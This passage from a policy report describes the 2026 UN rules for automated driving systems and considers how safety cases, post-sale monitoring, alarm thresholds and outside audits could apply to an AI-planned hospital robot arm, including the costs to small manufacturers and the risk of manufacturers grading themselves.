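Carmakers will probably be the first to work under a worldwide legal version of this approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, and is binding on countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into their own law.

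The binding regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

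Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main parts of the draft template. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system may drive, including types of road, weather and lighting. The manufacturer then writes a safety case to show that the remaining risk is reasonable, using simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. It also runs a safety management system that covers development through to use. Internal and independent external auditors check this system periodically. After the sale, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles, reports safety-relevant events to the authorities and updates its account of the hazards with what it learns. A recorder in each vehicle stores the necessary data.

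The rules require a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A similar standard could work well for the hospital arm. A competent and careful porter would not carry loose glass bottles on a crate or take away a patient's walking frame, and the standard would cover both cases without the manufacturer having to list them. Testing the arm would be harder than testing a car, because driving is one task with fairly clear rules and a collision is easy to recognise as a failure. With the arm, an assessor might need to know the patient to judge whether a porter should have moved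 the frame.

The vehicle rules also have unfinished parts. GlobalAutoRegs lists several proposals from October. Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain an accident. The Netherlands suggests an audited management system for AI, so that authorities wouldn't have to repeat the approval for each model update. The European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The United Kingdom found some requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa.

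### Authority to withdraw approval

If a safety case fails in service, someone must be able to restrict the product to protect people. During the drafting of the vehicle rules, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. If a car approved in one country causes problems in another, the second country may therefore have to rely on other powers or persuade the first to act.

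The hospital arm probably has no public approval to withdraw, because its manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity itself. Market surveillance authorities can restrict or recall the arm, but they don't receive its data. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate it issued for a learned safety component, but this doesn't give it control over the planning agent. In an emergency, the arm's own software would have to impose a restriction, and an authority could decide later whether to keep it. The hospital also needs to know its role, but Eide and Holt don't settle whether the supplier or the user of a robot should be responsible for its authorisation.

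### The work for notified bodies and small manufacturers

Notified bodies already audit some manufacturers' quality systems periodically, so they could also audit how a manufacturer maintains its safety case. They couldn't watch every robot. If a thousand robot arms each write 100 programs a day, reading all 100,000 programs at one minute each would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day. Notified bodies would instead have to check samples, investigate crossed thresholds and test whether the monitoring works. They would also need staff who understand AI agents.

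The cost would fall most heavily on small manufacturers because much of it doesn't depend on the number of robots sold. Suppose an engineer, an annual audit, a test arm and data storage cost €100,000 a year. A company with 1,000 arms in service pays €100 per arm, while a company with 20 pays €5,000. The small company also gathers safety evidence more slowly. If its 20 arms work 12 hours a day, it needs about three years and five months without an accident to support a claim that the accident rate is below one per 100,000 hours.

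Manufacturers could share some of this work. The United Kingdom is considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that several carmakers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. A small robot maker might buy a planning agent that comes with its own safety case. But the British paper warns that suppliers may withhold information and that legal responsibility may become unclear. The robot maker would still have to show that the assumptions in the agent's safety case hold for its own arm, gripper and customers.

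### Telling drift from noise

Thresholds work best for things that happen often. Suppose 2% of the arm's approved deliveries involve loose loads, and it makes 700 deliveries a week. The expected number of loose loads is 14 a week, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. If the alarm is set at 26, chance alone will trigger it about once in eight years on one arm. If the true share doubles to 4%, the alarm has roughly a two-in-three chance of going off each week, so the manufacturer will probably notice within two weeks.

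For a fleet of 1,000 arms, however, the same threshold produces about two false alarms a week, and more than 40 if the manufacturer tracks 20 such measures on each arm. Eide and Holt propose matching unreliable alarms with responses that take little effort. If a count is slightly high, someone might review a few recordings, while a count of 60 would mean immediately stopping the arm from carrying loose loads.

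Serious injuries are too rare for this method. At one injury per million hours, 1,000 arms working 12 hours a day would cause about four injuries a year, or about nine if the rate doubled. Seven injuries in a year would not be unusual at either rate, so people would be hurt before the manufacturer could tell whether the rate had doubled.

Near misses are more common than accidents and, if they predict them, can give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested this for cars on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, distance to the vehicle in front, ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving 88% of the time. That is useful, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would still be false. Nobody has comparable data for robots that write their own programs, and a robot passing close to a person would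 be a poor predictor of a missing walking frame.

### Manufacturers judging themselves

The manufacturer normally writes the safety case, chooses the thresholds and owns the data, so it can easily reach the answer it wants. This has happened even without AI. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Live data would not have changed that attitude. A manufacturer that believes its arm is safe can raise a threshold after each alarm and call the change calibration.

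Outside checks would therefore have to cover the thresholds as well as the results. An examiner could approve each threshold and the response it triggers before the sale, and require new approval before the manufacturer relaxes it. Eide and Holt suggest keeping the raw logs in a tamper-evident form, separate from the assessment of the robot's compliance, which can be revised. An authority with access to those logs could recalculate a sample of the results. For an arm on neither of the Machinery Regulation's lists, EU law currently gives no outside examiner any of these tasks, so a manufacturer that keeps its safety case up to date does so voluntarily and assesses the results itself.
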